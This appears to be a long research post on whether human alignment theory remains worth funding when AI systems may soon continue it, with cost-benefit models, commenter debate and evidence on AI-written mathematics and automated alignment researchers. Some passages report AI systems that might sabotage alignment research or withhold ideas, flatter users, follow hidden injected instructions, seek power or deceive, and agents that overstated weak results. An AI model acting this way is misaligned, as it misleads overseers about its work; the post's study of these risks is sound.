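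If AI systems multiply everyone's research effort by the same factor, the value in the first row does not change. The grant's ten researcher-years become 110, but everyone else's effort also grows elevenfold, so the grant still increases total effort by the same percentage. Under a log-uniform distribution, equal percentage increases have equal value.

With a minimum difficulty of 500, the grant adds nothing at the two-year deadline without AI help. Either kind of AI help raises the total at that deadline well above the minimum. In the additive model, the grant then adds 0.08 points at two years, but its contribution at eight years falls from 0.45 to 0.08 points and its average contribution goes down. In the multiplicative model, the grant adds 0.90 points at two years and its contributions at the two later deadlines don't change, so its average contribution is 3.5 times as high as without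 AI.

If AI multiplies human understanding, the two-year deadline accounts for 71% of the grant's value even with the higher minimum, which reverses the usual argument about short timelines. Similarly, the result for the S-curve changes because the multiplier moves the early total from the curve's flat start to a steep part.

### How much AI help there is

In the additive model, the grant can be worth more with a little AI help than with a lot. If the minimum is 500 researcher-years, 200 AI researcher-years would be just enough to bring the early total up to it, and the grant would be worth 0.41 points. As AI adds more, the grant's share of the total shrinks. Its value is back to 0.18 points at about 1,000 AI researcher-years and keeps falling after that.

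Any multiplier of 1.7 or more, not just 11, lifts the early total of 300 past 500 and gives the same 0.63 points, until the totals start to reach the maximum difficulty. A multiplier of 67 would take the total past 20,000 even at the two-year deadline, so AI would be certain to finish the work and the grant would add nothing. One of Nesov's readers asked whether his argument applied to ideas that need so much superintelligence to complete that the initial human progress is negligible. In this example it doesn't apply to them, whichever model is right.

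Both models simplify how research works. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Jones (2025) models AI's effect on a field as depending on the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them and how strong the bottlenecks are. A strict bottleneck produces the multiplicative model. If only people can supply one in every eleven units of research, 300 human units can support a total of at most 3,300, however much AI labour is added. Without any bottleneck, AI labour can replace human labour, and the additive model fits better.

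Doubling the AI effort may not double the progress. According to *Does AI speed up research?*, agents in March 2026 could find improvements to leading algorithms worth about a week of professional work, but running an agent twice didn't produce two weeks' worth. The paper compares the agents to a robot that picks all the apples below a certain height. If theoretical work is similar, 3,000 AI researcher-years might cover the accessible parts of a problem many times over without ever reaching the rest.

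The multiplicative model seems closer to people's experience with current systems. One reader told Gietelink Oldenziel that he gets value from language models only when he asks about something he almost knows already, because he can then reject the convincing wrong answers that usually come first. Another reader doubted that knowing enough to supervise would be a bottleneck for long. Perhaps the multiplicative model describes the first years of AI research and the additive model describes later years. A funder who thinks the two models are equally likely to describe the period that matters should value the grant at 0.28 points with the lower minimum and 0.35 with the higher one.

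### Raising the chance that anyone continues the line

Both models assume that AI systems will work on this line of research, but Nesov's argument is mainly about whether they will. A grant might lead someone to assign AI systems to this research by producing a clearer account of the problem, a convincing first result, or a person who can explain why it matters.

Suppose the grant raises by one percentage point the chance that AI systems pursue this line of research. With 3,300 researcher-years, a line that AI systems pursue succeeds 61% of the time, so the grant is worth 0.01 × 61, or 0.61 points, compared with the original 0.51. This overstates the gain, because people had an 8.8% chance of solving the problem by the early deadline without AI. Subtracting 8.8 from 61 before multiplying gives 0.52 points.

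The one percentage point is a guess, and the true figure probably depends on how well known the line of research already is. Agent foundations has a large published literature that AI systems can read, so another ten researcher-years may barely change the chance that someone takes it up. If an idea exists only in a few people's notes, the same amount of work, five people for two years, might produce an agenda that others can follow where there would otherwise be none. Nesov's argument therefore supports early work on neglected lines more than further work on famous ones.

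The grant's estimated value should also subtract what the AI labour would have achieved elsewhere. Nesov writes that research "rebalances the mix" of directions that people could hand to AI, so other directions get less. If the AI labour would otherwise have gone to a line of research with a 40% chance of delivering the same benefit, the grant gains only 0.21 points. If the other line had a better chance than 61%, drawing labour away from it does harm.

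### Whether the argument justifies the cost

In the comments on Nesov's post, Charbel-Raphaël agreed that a half-finished paper on decision theory would be better than nothing for a future AI researcher. But he guessed, without giving a calculation, that short timelines still reduce the usefulness of such research by about a factor of ten. The additive model gives a similar reduction in the first row of the table, but that row compares a world with AI help to one without it, whereas he compared short timelines with long ones. The multiplicative model gives no reduction, so his guess is reasonable only if he expects AI to replace human understanding more than depend on it.

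Even after a tenfold reduction, 0.05 points could be worth funding if there were no better use for the money. Charbel-Raphaël thinks there is, because time spent on theory takes away from experiments with existing systems, monitoring and policy when little time is left. Manheim answers part of this by observing that theorists are often not suited to experimental work, but that applies to people who already have theoretical skills, and a funder can give money to anyone.

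Carlsmith gives a more specific reason to put experiments first. People can test experimental work against new data and verify mathematics by formal methods. They can check much conceptual work only by thinking and arguing about it, and they have a poor record of reaching agreement that way. He would therefore automate experimental alignment research first, then use a great deal of it to learn how to evaluate the conceptual work that AI produces. For example, researchers could keep recent results in string theory out of an AI's training data, then test whether physicists from other fields could use the AI to reproduce them. He is cautiously optimistic that building an AI able to do all kinds of alignment research won't require major conceptual advances.

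This is a good argument about the order in which to automate the work, but less clearly an argument against paying human theorists now. Carlsmith expects conceptual research to be necessary for safe superintelligence, and says he isn't arguing for a particular balance. He also warns that alignment is a young field, with few examples for training AI systems and few experts to give them feedback. More conceptual research by people would supply some of both.

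A funder could also save the money to hire AI researchers, which Forethought thinks may become possible. In the additive model, a year of AI research adds as much as a year of human research, so saving is better as soon as AI labour costs less than human labour. If AI labour cost a tenth as much, the grant would buy 100 researcher-years and add about 0.6 points instead of 0.06.

Saving the money is harder to justify under the multiplicative model. Suppose the multiplier rises in proportion to AI labour, which again amounts to 3,000 researcher-years. The grant increases human effort at the two-year deadline by 3.3%. To match it, the saved money would have to increase AI labour by 3.3%, or 100 researcher-years, so AI labour would have to cost no more than a tenth as much as human labour. With a strict bottleneck, extra AI labour would not help at all. Forethought also thinks that if AI research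 becomes fully automated by 2027, people will have little time to use such labour before superintelligence arrives. Much of the saved money might then never do any good.

### Wrong ideas and convenient arguments

Charbel-Raphaël also worried that agent foundations may be heading in the wrong direction. If so, giving its ideas to AI systems could entrench the mistake. It might be better to give them less guidance of higher quality, perhaps about methods and how to check results.

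A capable AI system might notice that an idea is wrong and drop it. This is most likely when the mistake leads to a contradiction or a failed experiment, and least likely when the mistake is in the choice of question. For example, an AI system might work without error for a thousand researcher-years on a definition of "agent" that doesn't describe any machine people will build. It might also tell its users that their definition is good. Carlsmith lists this kind of flattery, called sycophancy, among the ways automated research could fail even if the AI has no hostile aims.

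But having no human theory wouldn't remove the danger, since the AI would still have to start from something, and people would be less able to judge its choice. Theorists can reduce the risk by recording what they tried, why it failed and which assumptions they doubt. Mis-Understandings, a commenter replying to Nesov, suggested that if AI help is coming soon, the most important things to produce are a way to verify an approach and evidence of whether it could ever work. Evidence that an approach can't work would count too, so a funder might prefer a project whose results could show that its own direction is mistaken.

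The suspicion of motivated reasoning is harder to answer. People who have spent years on long-term theory would welcome an argument that short timelines don't make it pointless. That is a reason to check whether the argument changes what they work on, though it doesn't make the premises false. Nikola Jurkovic pointed out that preparing research for AI systems has different priorities from doing research that people will finish. Theorists would spend more effort on making their work credible to others and on getting into a position to supervise AI, and they would postpone engineering-heavy projects until engineering takes less effort. A funder has reason to be sceptical if a theorist cites Nesov but proposes the same work she would have done with 30 years to spare.

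### Who will direct the AI systems

Jurkovic's main concern was whether AI systems would actually pursue a line of research. If the leaders of an AI company don't respect it, their AI workforce probably won't work on it, and the earlier research will have been wasted. He acknowledged that the systems might recognize its value themselves and persuade the leaders. Otherwise, theorists need credentials, good relations with the companies and a widely accepted explanation of how their research would help.

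Wentworth thought this overstated the importance of company leaders. No company was far ahead, and as long as one kept selling access to a model close to the best, outsiders could use it for their own research. He thought theorists should be learning how to get good research out of AI systems.

Lucas Teixeira replied that companies control the computing power, and that if AI could speed up AI development, they would keep more computing power for their own research and sell less. Alignment research outside the companies might still get faster, but it could fall behind the development of more capable systems, and he thought the relative speed was what mattered. Wentworth answered that several companies have plenty of computing power and only one needs to sell access. He also doubted that computing power would limit alignment research at all.

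Thane Ruthenis gave reasons why AI developers might all stop selling their best models. A model very useful for cyberattacks could bring lawsuits and political pressure, and one that can run a profitable business might earn more if its developer kept it. Companies might also sell only to large, vetted customers. If progress accelerated enough, a system 90 days behind the best could be about as far behind as GPT-2 was behind GPT-4. He suggested that a company friendly to alignment research should arrange early access and share it with a range of trusted researchers.

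Wentworth's position is stronger while access stays open and progress is steady than if AI research suddenly speeds up. The objections to it deserve considerable weight because Nesov wrote mainly about very short timelines. A funder can depend less on which of these happens by supporting theorists whom the companies already take seriously, or by paying for access as part of the grant.

Restricting outside researchers' access to AI labour lowers the chance of success but can raise the value of the grant. Suppose they get 300 researcher-years of AI labour instead of 3,000. In the additive model with a minimum difficulty of 200, the average chance of success falls from 62.5% to 30.5%, but the grant's value rises from 0.06 to 0.28 points, because human work matters more when there is less AI work to replace it. If nobody with access wants to continue the line of research, though, making it easier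 to hand over adds nothing to the grant's value.

### Whether people can trust the results

Another commenter, Kajus, wrote that everything depends on whether people can trust the AI that continues the work. Kabir Kumar objected that the argument seems to assume AI systems that are powerful enough to help greatly but have few goals or plans of their own. TAG, another commenter, replied in April 2025 that current systems are like that. Those systems are weak evidence about ones that could develop a theory by themselves.

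AI systems with goals of their own might sabotage alignment research or hold back their best ideas. Carlsmith thinks people would then need stricter ways to check the systems' work, and conceptual work is already the hardest to check. A subtly wrong proof that a machine will accept shutdown could be worse than no proof, because engineers might rely on it.

In the example, the effect of distrust on the grant's value depends on what happens when the AI is untrustworthy. Suppose there is a 50% chance that people can't trust it. If they recognise this, discard its work and still have time to use their own, the grant is worth the average of its values with and without AI help. With a minimum difficulty of 200, this raises its additive value from 0.06 to 0.28 points and leaves its multiplicative value at 0.51. The value of making continuation more likely falls from 0.61 points to about 0.3. If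 untrustworthy AI instead leads to a catastrophe that no theory could prevent, all three values fall by half.

One commenter, Haiku, considered the catastrophe much more likely and called Nesov's argument a way of making people feel better about what they were already doing. Haiku argued that the AI that people want to use will be misaligned, that safety research is far behind and can't catch up, and that governance is necessary and sufficient to prevent disaster. If Haiku is right, this counts against nearly every technical approach to safety, including most experimental work, so a funder has no particular reason to avoid theory.

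People should probably keep doing some research themselves in any case. Mis-Understandings mentioned ways of hiding information from AI systems and work that is hard to explain or judge, since researchers have less reason to assume good faith from an AI than from a colleague. Manheim thought AI could still be useful for such topics, although it would have to meet a higher standard.

### What each model says to fund now

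A funder who believes the additive model should spend little on theory that AI systems could soon do as well and more cheaply, and instead save money for AI labour or pay for methods that make it safe to use. Gietelink Oldenziel points out that many campaigners for a pause in AI development also seem to assume that research will go faster later, because the pause would have to allow a lot of progress in a limited time. In this model, human work keeps its value where AI can't speed it up. One commenter on Nesov's post gave ageing research as an example, because it needs data collected over decades. Conceptual research has few inputs like that, though it does need people who have had years to think.

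In the multiplicative model, the priority is people who can later direct AI research on a problem because they have worked on it themselves. A reader asked whether current safety research therefore matters more for training researchers than for the knowledge it produces, and Gietelink Oldenziel replied that both seemed significant. He also recommends ambitious plans that the next generation of AI is less likely to make obsolete.

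In *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, David Demitri Africa (2026) reaches a similar conclusion while planning his own team's research. He thinks AI is rapidly taking over work with clear instructions, such as running a specified experiment. Turning a vague concern into a precise question is harder, for example defining deceptive alignment well enough to write a test for it and trust the result. He expects AI to perhaps double researchers' productivity at this kind of work, with no larger jump before about September 2027. As execution gets easier, good direction becomes more valuable, so he would stop funding people mainly to carry out specified work and instead fund researchers with good judgement and the tools to support them.

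Africa admits that there is little evidence about AI's ability to formalise problems, and that a better way to check claims about alignment could let AI quickly automate much of this work too. But if his factor of two applied to a whole research line, it would be enough to produce the multiplicative result in the example. With a minimum difficulty of 500, doubling human effort raises the grant's value from 0.18 to 0.63 points, the same increase as multiplying effort by 11.

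A reader of Gietelink Oldenziel's post preferred funding oversight (ways to monitor AI systems and check their work) to training people to supervise a single problem. Better oversight would let people use more powerful models without raising the risk of catastrophe, and it would benefit every line of research. Gietelink Oldenziel objected that nobody can measure that risk scientifically, and that doing so would require the theory in question. The reader suggested a looser standard, which treats two plans as equally risky if they worry the safety team equally. That standard is enough to compare two ways of running the same model, but it wouldn't help much if the team didn't know what to worry about.

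The same discussion included a useful way to sort the problems people could work on before AI systems can do most research. Some, such as oversight, have to be solved before people can use AI safely for research. Others, such as very conceptual questions and policy, will still be hard to speed up with AI. A third kind is hard to hand over to AI now but might become easy to hand over after a few years of preparation. The example given was the theoretical work of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit.

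Nesov's argument also supports this kind of preparation. A grant might pay theorists to write down the problem, list the properties a solution needs, explain the failed attempts and develop a test that an AI-generated answer would have to pass. For the shutdown problem, the test might be a collection of simulated machines, some of which build successors, on which any proposed rule would have to work. Five people could probably make real progress on this work in two years, even if human researchers would need decades to find the rule itself.

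## What AI systems have shown they can do with unfinished theory

How much such a handover would achieve depends on how well AI systems do research, which varies greatly by task. By late 2026, they had produced hundreds of mathematical results and had outperformed experienced researchers' ideas on numerically scored alignment tasks. They had done badly on open-ended projects, and there was little direct evidence of how well they handled conceptual problems such as the shutdown rule.

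### Why checkable research should come first

Carlsmith wants people to first automate research they can check with experiments or formal proofs, and automate conceptual research later. Work is easiest to check when success means increasing a number, such as the speed of a program.

Developers can train an AI directly on the results of a reliable check, and people who can tell good output from bad can keep adjusting the system until it works. Without such a check, the AI may learn to produce work that only looks good, or people may be unable to judge what it produces.

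Carlsmith argues that we would have to rely more on the argument itself when judging an AI's conceptual work than when judging a colleague's. We usually know something about how a colleague arrived at an argument, for instance that she was honestly trying to get it right, and we have less evidence of that kind about an AI.

If Carlsmith is right, AI systems should become good at proving things about a theory well before anyone can rely on them to decide what the theory should say.

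### Mathematics with checkable proofs

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. According to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant, in 372 groups of related papers. The average result used about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. If each group answered one problem, the model succeeded on about 9% of the problems, but the groups may not match the problems one to one.

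Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that about 42% of the main results have a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The rest have only ordinary written arguments, most of which still need independent review. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error in one also affected the other two, and it revised 14 more. The independent panel of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted about the release has not endorsed the results.

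Even a formal proof leaves some work for people. SiliconANGLE's (2026) article on ten earlier OpenAI results points out that a mathematician still has to confirm that each formal statement matches the open problem and judge whether the result matters. Someone also has to check that the result is new. In October 2025, an OpenAI vice president claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but it had found existing solutions in the literature. A funder of alignment research needn't worry much about novelty, since an existing solution that alignment researchers had overlooked would be just as useful as a new one.

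Getting the statement right matters much more. Suppose theorists wrote the requirements for a shutdown rule in Lean. An AI system might find a rule and prove that it meets them, or prove that no rule can, and a computer could check either proof. But the computer couldn't check whether the formal definition of "provoking a shutdown" covered a machine that frightens its operators. If the definition left that case out, the rule could be unsafe even though the proof was correct.

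A September test by the research group Epoch AI, described in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), gives a better idea of how often AI succeeds on hard problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing Erdős's problems, chose 68 unsolved conjectures that he considered difficult and important. Five models each got one attempt at every conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours per attempt. An answer counted only if it passed a formal proof checker. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four models solved none.

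Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts with larger budgets. Across all attempts, which cost more than $220,000, Astra solved five of the 68 conjectures. It solved two of them on every attempt and the other three on only some. Another 172 attempts on most of the remaining conjectures solved nothing. This fits the apple-picking comparison in *Does AI speed up research?*, since a few repeats helped but most of the extra effort went on problems the model couldn't solve.

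Newer models may matter more than extra attempts. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that by 29 October people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68, many of them through OpenAI's release. That figure isn't directly comparable with Astra's score, since OpenAI's model wasn't limited to Epoch AI's budget. Requiring a formal proof can also add a lot of work. An earlier OpenAI proof about an Erdős problem took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language but 1.2 million lines in Lean, mostly because nobody had yet formalised a result it relied on.

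It is harder to say how much these successes depended on people. The Indian Express's *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* cites a report that nearly all the October results came from a single agent answering a single prompt. That would leave little room for human guidance, but OpenAI hasn't published the prompts. Earlier human research clearly helped in at least one case. Scientific American found that the key step in a result by Astra combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. Nesov hopes for this kind of continuation, in which an AI system combines ideas that people had published but not yet put together.

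Mathematicians have also asked whether AI-generated solutions are clear enough for others to build on, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. An engineer might be able to use a correct theorem without understanding its proof, but if the definitions turned out to be wrong, theorists would need to understand the proof to work out what could be saved.

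### Alignment tasks with a score

Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, tested AI researchers on ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models:

- agreeing with a user's false beliefs
- complying with harmful requests disguised by a "jailbreak"
- following instructions hidden in documents or tool results
- seeking power
- deception
- making claims that a source doesn't support
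- social bias
- violating privacy
- exploiting a flawed measure of success
- hiding uncertainty

For each failure, five agents built with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed ways to retrain a small language model, and ran each method for about 30 minutes on one processor. A separate program scored the retrained model on three to five public benchmarks and rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at general tasks. The agents never saw the test questions, and another benchmark stayed hidden from them to test whether the improvement carried over.

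The best methods reduced all ten failures and beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark each time. They also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. But when the agents optimised for only one benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over to other tests, so the result depends on people having already found several good ways to measure the failure.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in technical AI safety supplied 30 ideas, covering seven of the ten failures. They could spend up to eight hours on the task. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to surpass the human ideas. Anthropic says in a summary of the work that for deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one, while the human researchers closed 20%.

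The comparison was uneven, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The human researchers submitted ideas but couldn't test and improve them. The agents' figure is the best of about 150 scored methods, which overstates their performance because the scores are noisy. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the test of general ability and scored above zero, so the agents had little to beat. The work came out of a fellowship programme at Anthropic, which makes the model behind the agents.

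A second comparison is more relevant to choosing between the additive and multiplicative models. Chen and colleagues started 30 new runs by giving the agents a human idea to try first, and compared them with 30 runs where the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well, so for tasks with a good score, extra human guidance didn't multiply what the agents achieved. But all the agents had read the same literature, so the experiment doesn't show how they would have done without earlier human research.

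Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an earlier trial on how people might supervise AI systems smarter than themselves. The agents worked on a measurable version of this question, how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. Anthropic says they outperformed human researchers. But people first had to turn a broad worry into a task with a score, and the score doesn't measure how well the task represents that worry.

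### Open-ended research projects

Claude Opus 4.8 did much worse when it had to decide for itself what would count as a good answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. For each question, they gave an agent six days, $3,000 to spend on the AI model, additional credits for experiments and full internet access. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as if reviewing them for the conference.

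One agent's paper scored 2 out of 6 and the other's scored 1, both clear rejections. The agents did all the engineering without help and proposed directions close to those in the original papers. But they tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets, then presented weak negative results as important findings. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction afterwards. They finished with time to spare and more than half of their AI model budget unspent.

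Other AI systems reviewed the agents' drafts and raised many of the problems that the human authors later found. In dozens of rounds, the agents' own reviews never recommended acceptance. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the research. This suggests that checking is only part of the difficulty, since the agents had useful criticism and still couldn't turn it into a better project. Developers could perhaps train them to do so if they had a reliable way to score the final result.

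The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues accept these limits but consider the papers' poor quality unambiguous. Another run on one of the questions, using GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, produced nearly all the same problems. Two questions are a very small sample, and neither model was the strongest available by the autumn. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test more papers and newer models.

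Some AI-written papers have passed ordinary peer review, but that is weak evidence against this result. AI Scientist-v2, for example, produced three papers for a 2025 workshop, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. Kirgis and colleagues point out that developers can submit many papers and publicise only the acceptances, and that conference reviews vary a lot. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second round.

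The same AI model did well with a score and badly without one, which supports Carlsmith's argument. But Chen and colleagues' agents also ran short experiments that they could repeat many times, while the open-ended projects required several days of planning. Checkability probably mattered, but the two experiments don't separate its effect from that of task length.

### Researchers' accounts of conceptual work

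Evidence about conceptual research comes mostly from people who use AI in their work. The agent foundations theorists who reported almost no help with new theory are one example. Africa, writing in March 2026 about his own team's alignment research, says three of its five research programmes lacked the right precise questions. An AI system could suggest 20 ways to make an idea precise, but a person had to decide which one captured the original concern.

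He gives the example of a language model's "persona", which researchers could define as a stable pattern of behaviour that the model keeps returning to, as a hidden variable, or as a cluster in the model's internal activity. Someone could prove theorems about any of these, but a proof wouldn't show which definition helps predict dangerous behaviour.

These accounts may already be out of date. Africa also estimated that AI would take 6 to 12 months longer to automate well-defined theoretical work than machine-learning experiments. OpenAI published its manuscripts about seven months later. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that in September Astra set a record on mathematical benchmarks but trailed another model in software engineering. It now seems doubtful that mathematics lags behind. Africa's factor of two for making vague problems precise could also be too low, but none of the October results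 test it.

AI systems have solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. This weakens one reason for thinking that conceptual research will be the last kind they can do, which is that they have no insight. It seems more likely that they can have good ideas when a problem is precise, but still have difficulty choosing the problem and recognising a useful answer. Carlsmith's argument is consistent with this.

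### A forecast of what AI will speed up first

*Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* applies similar reasoning to AI development as a whole. It compares when different areas of research will first make ten years' progress, at today's rate, in a single year, and forecasts that most research on making AI more capable will reach this point before safety research does.

The forecaster scored five areas of safety research and five areas of capabilities research from 1 to 10 on seven factors. A higher score meant that AI could speed up the area more easily. The factors were task length, need for insight, amount of training data, quality of feedback, dependence on computing power, risk of sabotage by AI systems and companies' incentive to automate the work. Feedback and computing power had the largest weights. The scores combined the forecaster's judgements with ratings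 by several AI models.

The forecast gave capabilities research an average score of 6.45 and safety research 5.21. Alignment theory scored 4.04, the lowest of all ten areas. It got 1.38 for feedback and 1.50 for insight, but the full 10 for computing power, because theorists rarely wait for expensive experiments. Without the computing factor, its overall score would be 1.6. The forecast therefore gives little reason to expect a speed-up in theory soon, but it implies that progress could be fast once AI systems can do the work.

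A way of checking alignment theory might also raise its score. If its feedback were as good as that of research on training efficiency, which scored 9.12 on feedback, its overall score would rise from 4.04 to 6.29, close to the average for capabilities research. One way to improve the feedback would be to set tests that a proposed shutdown rule had to pass, provided theorists agreed that they were the right tests.

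The forecaster spent about a week on this and asks readers to take the conclusions lightly. The results depend heavily on the weights, and a general improvement in AI could speed up every area at about the same time. The averages also hide some overlap. Research on new methods for the first, most expensive stage of training scored 5.37, lower than three of the five safety areas, because it depends so much on computing power.

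A reader objected to the scores for task length, arguing that once AI systems can do work that takes people a week, measuring whether a new system is more capable will take a long time, while many alignment studies could still use short tasks. The forecaster was willing to defer on this point. The objection could change the order for experimental safety research, but it matters less for alignment theory, which scored only 2.12 for task length.

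### Which model fits which kind of work

These results suggest using the additive model for research that people can check easily. AI systems may soon be able to take over much of the work of proving precisely stated results or finding training methods that improve scores on a set of benchmarks. Chen and colleagues put the cost of running one of their agents at about $4 an hour, compared with the $150 an hour they paid human researchers.

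If that price difference applied to the whole research line in the running example, and an hour of AI work achieved as much as an hour of human work, the grant would buy 375 researcher-years of AI labour. In the additive model with a minimum difficulty of 200, this would add about 2.2 points, while ten researcher-years of human work would add 0.06. The $4 figure excludes the cost of running the experiments, and Epoch AI's repeated attempts suggest that extra AI labour often achieves nothing. Even so, the gap is large enough that a funder should be reluctant to pay people for this kind of work.

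The multiplicative model seems better for work where people still have to choose the definitions and judge the answers. Most research lines contain both kinds of work. If AI systems can do a share *s* of a line cheaply and people move to the rest, then

multiplier = 1 / (1 − s)

If AI does half of the work, the same number of people can complete twice as much. With a minimum difficulty of 500, the grant is worth 0.63 points if the multiplier is 1.7, which would require AI to do about 40% of the work. With the S-curve, having AI do half of the work would raise the grant's value from 0.21 to 0.53 points.

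Nobody has measured this share for conceptual research. Proofs, code and literature searches could plausibly make up 40% of the work in a mathematical line such as agent foundations, but probably less in a line that is mainly informal argument. The formula also assumes that the people whose routine work AI takes over are good at the rest, which won't always be true.

A funder who had considered the two models equally likely should therefore give more weight to the multiplicative one for conceptual work. If she gives it 80%, the grant is worth 0.42 points with a minimum difficulty of 200 and 0.52 with a minimum of 500, compared with 0.28 and 0.35 at even odds. She shouldn't go much further yet, because the evidence is indirect. Kirgis and colleagues found that agents did badly on their own, but did not show that better human understanding would have helped them. The only experiment discussed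 here that varied human guidance found no benefit from it, although its tasks had a clear score.

A funder could test the multiplicative model by adapting Kirgis and colleagues' method. One group of agents would get only a conceptual problem, and another would also get the unfinished theory and a record of failed attempts. Theorists would grade the results without knowing which group produced them. At a few thousand dollars a run, plus the theorists' time, a small trial would cost far less than ten researcher-years. If the unfinished theory made no difference, the funder would have good reason to doubt that further human work on it would help AI systems continue it.

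## What a few very large payoffs do to the calculation

So far, every complete solution has been worth 1, and a grant's value has depended on how likely it is to produce one. But some results may be worth far more than others. A distribution has a fat tail when rare, very large numbers make up much of its average. Difficulties, deadlines and the values of results can all have fat tails, and a fat tail in each affects a grant's value differently.

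A fat tail in difficulty means that the problem might need far more work than people could ever do. A one-in-four chance of this reduces the grant's value by a quarter, just as a one-in-four chance that the problem is unsolvable would. The reduction is the same whether the problem would then need a million researcher-years or a billion, although the average difficulty would be very different.

The deadline works in much the same way. If the latest deadline in the example were 200 years away instead of 20, the average deadline would rise from about 7 years to 43. But with a minimum difficulty of 200 researcher-years, the grant's value would fall only from 0.51 to 0.47 points, because little of that value came from the latest deadline.

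Difficulty and timing affect the chance of success, which must be between 0 and 1. The grant's value is that chance multiplied by the value of a result, so if a solution were worth six times as much and no harder to find, the grant would be worth six times as much. A fat tail in the value of results can therefore change the estimate much more than difficulty or timing can.

### A Pareto distribution of project values

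Suppose the funder is choosing among many small theoretical projects. The least valuable is worth 1 unit, and the share of projects worth more than x units is

x^(−α)

This is the Pareto distribution again, now describing value instead of difficulty. A smaller shape, α, means a fatter tail. If α is above 1, the average project is worth α/(α − 1), and the most valuable fraction p of projects holds this share of the total value:

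p^(1 − 1/α)

With a shape of 3, the average project is worth 1.5 and the top 1% of projects account for about 5% of the value. With a shape of 1.2, the average is 6 and the top 1% account for about 46%. The median project is then worth only 1.8, and 88% of projects are worth less than the average. A funder who looked at a handful of typical projects would probably underestimate the field.

The expected value of the best project also grows faster with the number of projects when the tail is fat. Among n projects, the expected number worth more than x is n × x^(−α), which equals 1 when x is n^(1/α). The expected value of the best project is roughly proportional to n^(1/α). Having ten times as many projects multiplies it by about 6.8 when the shape α is 1.2, but only by about 2.2 when α is 3.

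Even these averages depend on rare, very large payoffs. With a shape of 1.2, the best of 100 projects is worth 258 on average, out of an expected total of 600, but half the time it is worth less than about 63.

### Research cannot remove more than all of a risk

The Pareto distribution has no upper limit, but the value of reducing a risk does. If the least valuable project achieves 1% of a complete solution, no project can be worth more than 100 times as much.

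If we count every value above a cap of c as equal to c, the average becomes

1 + (1 − c^(1 − α)) / (α − 1)

With a shape of 1.2, a cap of 100 cuts the average from 6 to about 4.0. Only one project in 250 reaches the cap, but the value of those projects above it made up a third of the original average. With a shape of 3, the cap makes almost no difference.

The table gives the expected value of the best project.

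| Number of projects | Shape 3 | Shape 1.2 | Shape 1.2, capped at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 6 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 2.9 | 38 | 18 |
| 100 | 6.3 | 258 | 65 |
| 1,000 | 14 | 1,760 | nearly 100 |

If payoffs have no cap, it is always worth searching for a better project, but with a cap, going from 100 projects to 1,000 raises the expected payoff of the best one by only about half.

The cap matters less if each project is tiny compared with the whole problem. If the least valuable project achieves 0.01% of a solution, the cap is 10,000 and the average is 5.2. The cap also keeps the average finite when the tail is very fat. With a shape of 1, the average is infinite without a cap and 5.6 with a cap of 100.

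The same limit applies to all the projects together. An average project in the capped example removes 4% of the risk. If each of ten such projects removes 4% of whatever risk the others leave, together they remove about 34%, rather than the 40% you get by adding them up. Adding up 100 projects would give 400%, which is impossible. A funder who already supports many promising projects should therefore value another one somewhat less.

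### One dominant discovery

Fat tails also disrupt the roughly logarithmic returns that Cotton-Barratt derived for whole fields, which is why he excluded fields with one dominant discovery. Suppose that in his field of 100 problems, one is worth 99 units and each of the others is worth 1. Researchers solve the easiest problems first, and the valuable one is the 80th.

Doubling total effort from 462 to 924 units raises the field's total benefit from 65 to 79. The next 47 units, a 5% increase in effort, raise it to 178. After that, each solved problem again adds 1 to the total.

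If the funder doesn't know which problem is the valuable one, her expected payoff is still smooth, as it is with a threshold of unknown height, because each problem is worth 1.98 units on average. But the field's past results are a poor guide to the next problem's value. If researchers have solved 79 problems without finding the valuable one, it must be among the other 21, and the next problem has an expected value of 5.7. Once they find it, the expected value drops to 1. A funder who judged the field by its recent results would be too pessimistic just before the discovery and much too optimistic just after it.

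### How skewed results are in practice

Internet companies have detailed data on the value of new ideas because they test thousands of them. In an A/B test, a company shows some users a new version of a product and others the old one, then compares their behaviour. Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2018), in *A/B Testing*, analysed about 1,500 tests from Microsoft's search engine, Bing. They estimated that the distribution of the ideas' true values had a tail with a shape parameter between 1 and 2. Their later overview, *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests* (2019), uses 1.31 and cites evidence of fat tails at Facebook and eBay.

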